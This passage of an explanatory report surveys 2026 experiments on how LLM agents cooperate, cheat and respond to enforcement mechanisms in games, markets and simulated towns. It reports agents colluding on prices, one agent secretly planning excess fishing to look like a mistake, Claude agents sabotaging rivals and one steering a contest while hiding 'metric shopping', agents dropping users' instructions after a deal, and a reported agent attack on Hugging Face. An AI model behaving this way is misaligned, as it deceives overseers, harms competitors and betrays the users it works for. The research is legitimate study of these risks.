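| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
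| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which the models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that could make the mechanism work, and nearly all cheating disappeared.

Reputation is the closest of the four to community enforcement, and it did worst. Players could not exclude a bad partner, only cheat them in return. They cheated 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had cheated in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A market needs the opposite pattern if cheats are to fear starting again as newcomers.

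Seeing more past rounds can make an AI agent less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that one model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemmas when it saw one past round but in only 25% when it saw 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they saw.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde warns against using these scores to rank families of mechanisms, because the study tried only one or two versions of each. Reputation may have done badly because the players had no agreed way to interpret a partner's history. Kandori's labels, such as "good standing", would have given them one. Contracts and mediation may have benefited from the vote, which meant all the players could use one good proposal.

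The models usually explained their moves in terms of their own points, as an agent that weighs losses would. A better test is whether they cooperate less when another round is less likely. Tewolde and colleagues varied that chance between 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma. Under repetition this made little difference, but it shouldn't have made much, because cooperating with a partner that never forgives was the better choice throughout that range. Even at 70%, cheating such a partner gains 1 point and loses 2.3 on average in later rounds. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, which is hard to explain if they cooperated for fear of losing future points.

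### Changing the stakes and changing the words

A clearer test varies the loss enough to change which choice is best. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players started with 40 units each and could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, each player had a known probability of losing everything it had kept.

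If each member of a group contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 36 on average when the risk of disaster is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off only at the higher risk. Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

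Four of the five AI models paid about 20 units each whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, which wasted their money. Huynh and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in neutral language and told the players that only their own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average payment per player.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, new prompt | 10% risk, new prompt | 90% risk, new prompt |
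|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A group that maximised its average earnings would pay 0, 0, 0 and 20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close, and only under the new prompt. One sentence about the goal changed Claude's and Gemini's behaviour at zero risk far more than raising the risk from 10% to 90% did. Caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk, though extreme caution could explain their steady payments when there is some, since a player strongly averse to ending up with nothing might sensibly pay 20 to remove even a 10% risk.

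When questioned outside the game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but they kept paying the same amounts when they played. An agent that can explain a penalty correctly may therefore still fail to act on it.

Selection was less helpful here than in *CoopEval*. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen, which often paid nothing in the last round. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In larger populations, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and Gemini nearly always paid its exact share. Market competition could therefore produce good or bad members, depending partly on how many agents compete.

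### Punishing cheats in a marketplace

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market closer to ordinary trade. Eighteen agents running the model DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with a limited set of neighbours, and either side of a trade could take the goods and deliver nothing. After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen began adding traders programmed to cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34. The table shows the honest agents' earnings under eight sets of rules.

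| Rules | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| **Agents can drop and add trading partners** | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| **Regulator with fines and suspensions** | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Messages only** | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Court** | 206 | 189 | 852 |
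| **Agents can pay to punish others** | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Two of these rules involve exclusion. Agents that could change partners stopped dealing with cheats, and the regulator issued warnings, then rising fines, then a three-round suspension. Under both rules, honest agents earned about the same at the beginning as at the end, when nearly half of the traders were cheats. With messages alone, their earnings fell by 11%.

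The programmed cheats would have cheated under any penalty, so the experiment shows how well exclusion protected the other traders but not whether the threat of it deters cheating. The other traders could also exclude these cheats easily, because nobody depended on their goods the way the pubs in the first section depended on their brewer.

Mediation did better still because it was free and neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator. Punishment after the fact did badly. An agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another, but Ng and Shen think most preferred to leave the punishing to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even if nobody had punished anyone, the market with punishment should have earned about as much as the one with messages alone. It earned about 40% less, even before the programmed cheats arrived.

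The court charged a fee of 1 per complaint, awarded 3 to a victim that won, and fined anyone who brought an invalid complaint another 2. A victim that was sure to win gained only 2, and one that put its chances of winning below 60% would expect a net loss from complaining.

Contracts were the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, but here they did worse than no mechanism. Each pair of traders had to propose, review and sign its own contract, and trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6. Tewolde's warning against judging a whole family of mechanisms by one version seems well founded.

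Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language models told to wreck the mediated market. The most damaging models cited real trades and added accusations nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. Honest agents traded less with one another and earned 13% less. Any network that relies on gossip has this weakness, as the case of Abun ben Sadaqa in Jerusalem shows.

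Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance. Their first attempt at a saboteur raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, about as much as the 15% gap between mediation and the next best rule.

### An offender that fines did not change

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town called CoordX World. The researchers modelled it on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of Grok agents had become extremely violent. Each town had ten agents, all running Grok 4.20, who could work, talk, vote and make proposals. They could also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and burn down buildings. Across four studies, the researchers ran 79 simulations, each lasting two or three in-game days, and published their predictions before each study.

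To prevent crime, software checked each action against a list and refused the forbidden ones. In the eight runs that used this rule in the first two studies, the agents attempted 124 crimes and completed none. In one run that instead allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up the quota for intimidation and switched to punching, so a list of forbidden acts has to be complete. The software also has to be able to recognise each act on the list. It could refuse a punch, but it could not tell whether a permitted message was a lie.

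Under deterrence, the crime went ahead, but the offender lost *Influence*, a score that determined its pay, if a victim or witness reported the crime and the report was proved. In one version, proof depended on witnesses and often failed. In the other, a signed record of every action established whether the report was true.

In the second study, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. The five runs with the signed record had 260 crimes, those with witnesses had 267, and those with no enforcement had 191. The third study let agents report from anywhere. The signed record then proved 36 of 39 reports, while witnesses proved 21 of 50. There were 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 with witnesses.

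In the third study, one agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one game hour. Offenders also committed crimes against agents who had reported them.

Anchor's prompt told it to "manufacture productive conflict" through physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict instead of as a loss. Anchor seems to have been following its prompt, but the fines were too small to show whether it was also weighing gains and losses, because an agent that did so perfectly would have kept offending too. An intimidation, the most common crime, gained the offender 80 Influence, and a proven report lost them 210. Crime therefore brought a net gain unless the authorities proved more than 38% of offences, and even with the signed record they proved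 only 31%.

The other nine agents, whose prompts did not ask for fights, behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. In the second study, they committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses, and 9 with the signed record. In the third, they committed 28 with witnesses and 11 with the record. But the prompts also told the agents how likely proof was, so the statement "a reported crime is always proven" may have reduced crime by itself.

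These results come from one model and, in effect, one offender that the researchers had prompted to offend. Other models might respond to fines, and an agent might respond to exclusion even if it ignored fines.

### When the host is dishonest

In the first three studies, an honest program judged every case. In the fourth, the agents were divided among three organisations, and the one that included Anchor hosted the town. That organisation ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and decided every complaint.

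No agent committed a crime while the host was honest. The researchers then programmed the host to allow its own agents' crimes, delete them from the log and file false reports against the other organisations. Anchor committed 71 crimes in five runs, and 39 of the victims belonged to its own organisation. The host rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 false ones, so innocent agents paid the fines.

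This is the simplest form of capture. Another version prevented it by giving each organisation its own copy of a signed record. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations' software accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's found the crime in its copy. The same attempts to cheat then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the protocol behind this record, and all three authors designed its system of rules, so they had an interest in its success. They reported every run and published their data. They also acknowledge that the result follows from the design, since the host could not outvote the others. The agents had no way to attack the software. Two dishonest organisations could still have colluded to convict the third's agents. Each organisation could also have blocked everything the others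 did, much as the United States blocks the appointment of appeals judges at the WTO, but the programmed host never tried this.

The victims, the honest organisations' agents, filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected them to stop once complaints achieved nothing. The agents did not retaliate, and none of them proposed to remove an agent of the host's organisation, although the rules allowed it. Members may therefore fail to exclude a cheat even when they meet the excluders' condition.

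### Whether more capable models cooperate less

If the agents in these experiments respond poorly to penalties, later models might respond better, but they might also find more ways to gain by cheating. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven copies of a model in a game where each received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a common fund. Before each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions.

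Most of the older models chose the group with sanctions and contributed generously. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people gave in a similar experiment. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much worse. For example, o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens and chose that group only 28% of the time. Choosing the group without sanctions was a mild form of exit.

The cooperative models hardly ever punished anyone, whereas people in that experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Human groups in the expulsion experiment described earlier also relied on punishment. The older models probably cooperated because they were inclined to. If so, their good behaviour is no evidence that a threat would restrain them.

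More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had one model, o3-mini, reason more, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. In *CoopEval*, Gemini scored about the same with and without reasoning, and nearly all the newer models cheated when nothing discouraged it. They had been told to maximise their own points, so cheating was the correct response to the instruction.

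How often a model cooperates seems to depend more on its developer than on its size. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation did. Four Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which also measured cooperation before adding any enforcement, Claude cooperated every time, Grok 16% of the time and Qwen never.

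Experiments with shared resources also give little reason to expect more capable agents to cooperate better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier work in which most groups of AI agents used up a renewable resource, and finds that stronger reasoning does not reliably help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the physicist Neil Johnson had seven very small models compete for a resource with limited capacity. When the resource could serve fewer than half of them at once, populations of varied models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than populations of simple, identical models. When it could serve more than about half, the varied populations did better. Johnson also cites work in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

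One agent can ruin a shared resource if the others tolerate small violations. In a fishing game in *Social Priors* (2026), an antisocial agent joined four others that could sustain the stock without it. It caught 30 tons in the first month while they each caught 10, and it agreed to a limit of 10 when they objected. Privately, it planned to catch 12 because such a small excess would look like a mistake. No group with such an agent sustained its stock for the full 12 months. The agent's plan shows that an agent can weigh the chance of punishment, but this may only help it cheat more carefully.

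### When agents make the rules

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had conflicting goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another by locking accounts and running scripts that shut down rival processes.

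The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness and capability can develop separately.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament comparing the performance of each version of the program. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave up their assignments and accepted the result.

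Nobody broke a rule in this tournament, and there was no dishonest host. The winner gained control by influencing how the contest would be judged, much as Lübeck did by drafting the proposals for the Hanseatic diets. The losers kept their word even though it meant abandoning their users' instructions. These agents could therefore keep an agreement with one another, but such agreements can still be bad for the people they work for.

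Anthropic's pricing experiment shows the same danger more clearly. Three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

Grace's account of law among AIs depends on some of them reporting such plots. The agents in CoordX World did report crimes, but those crimes had victims among the agents, and the town gave them a way to complain. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation published by the evaluator METR. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no current evidence that any of these agents tried to report or stop the others.
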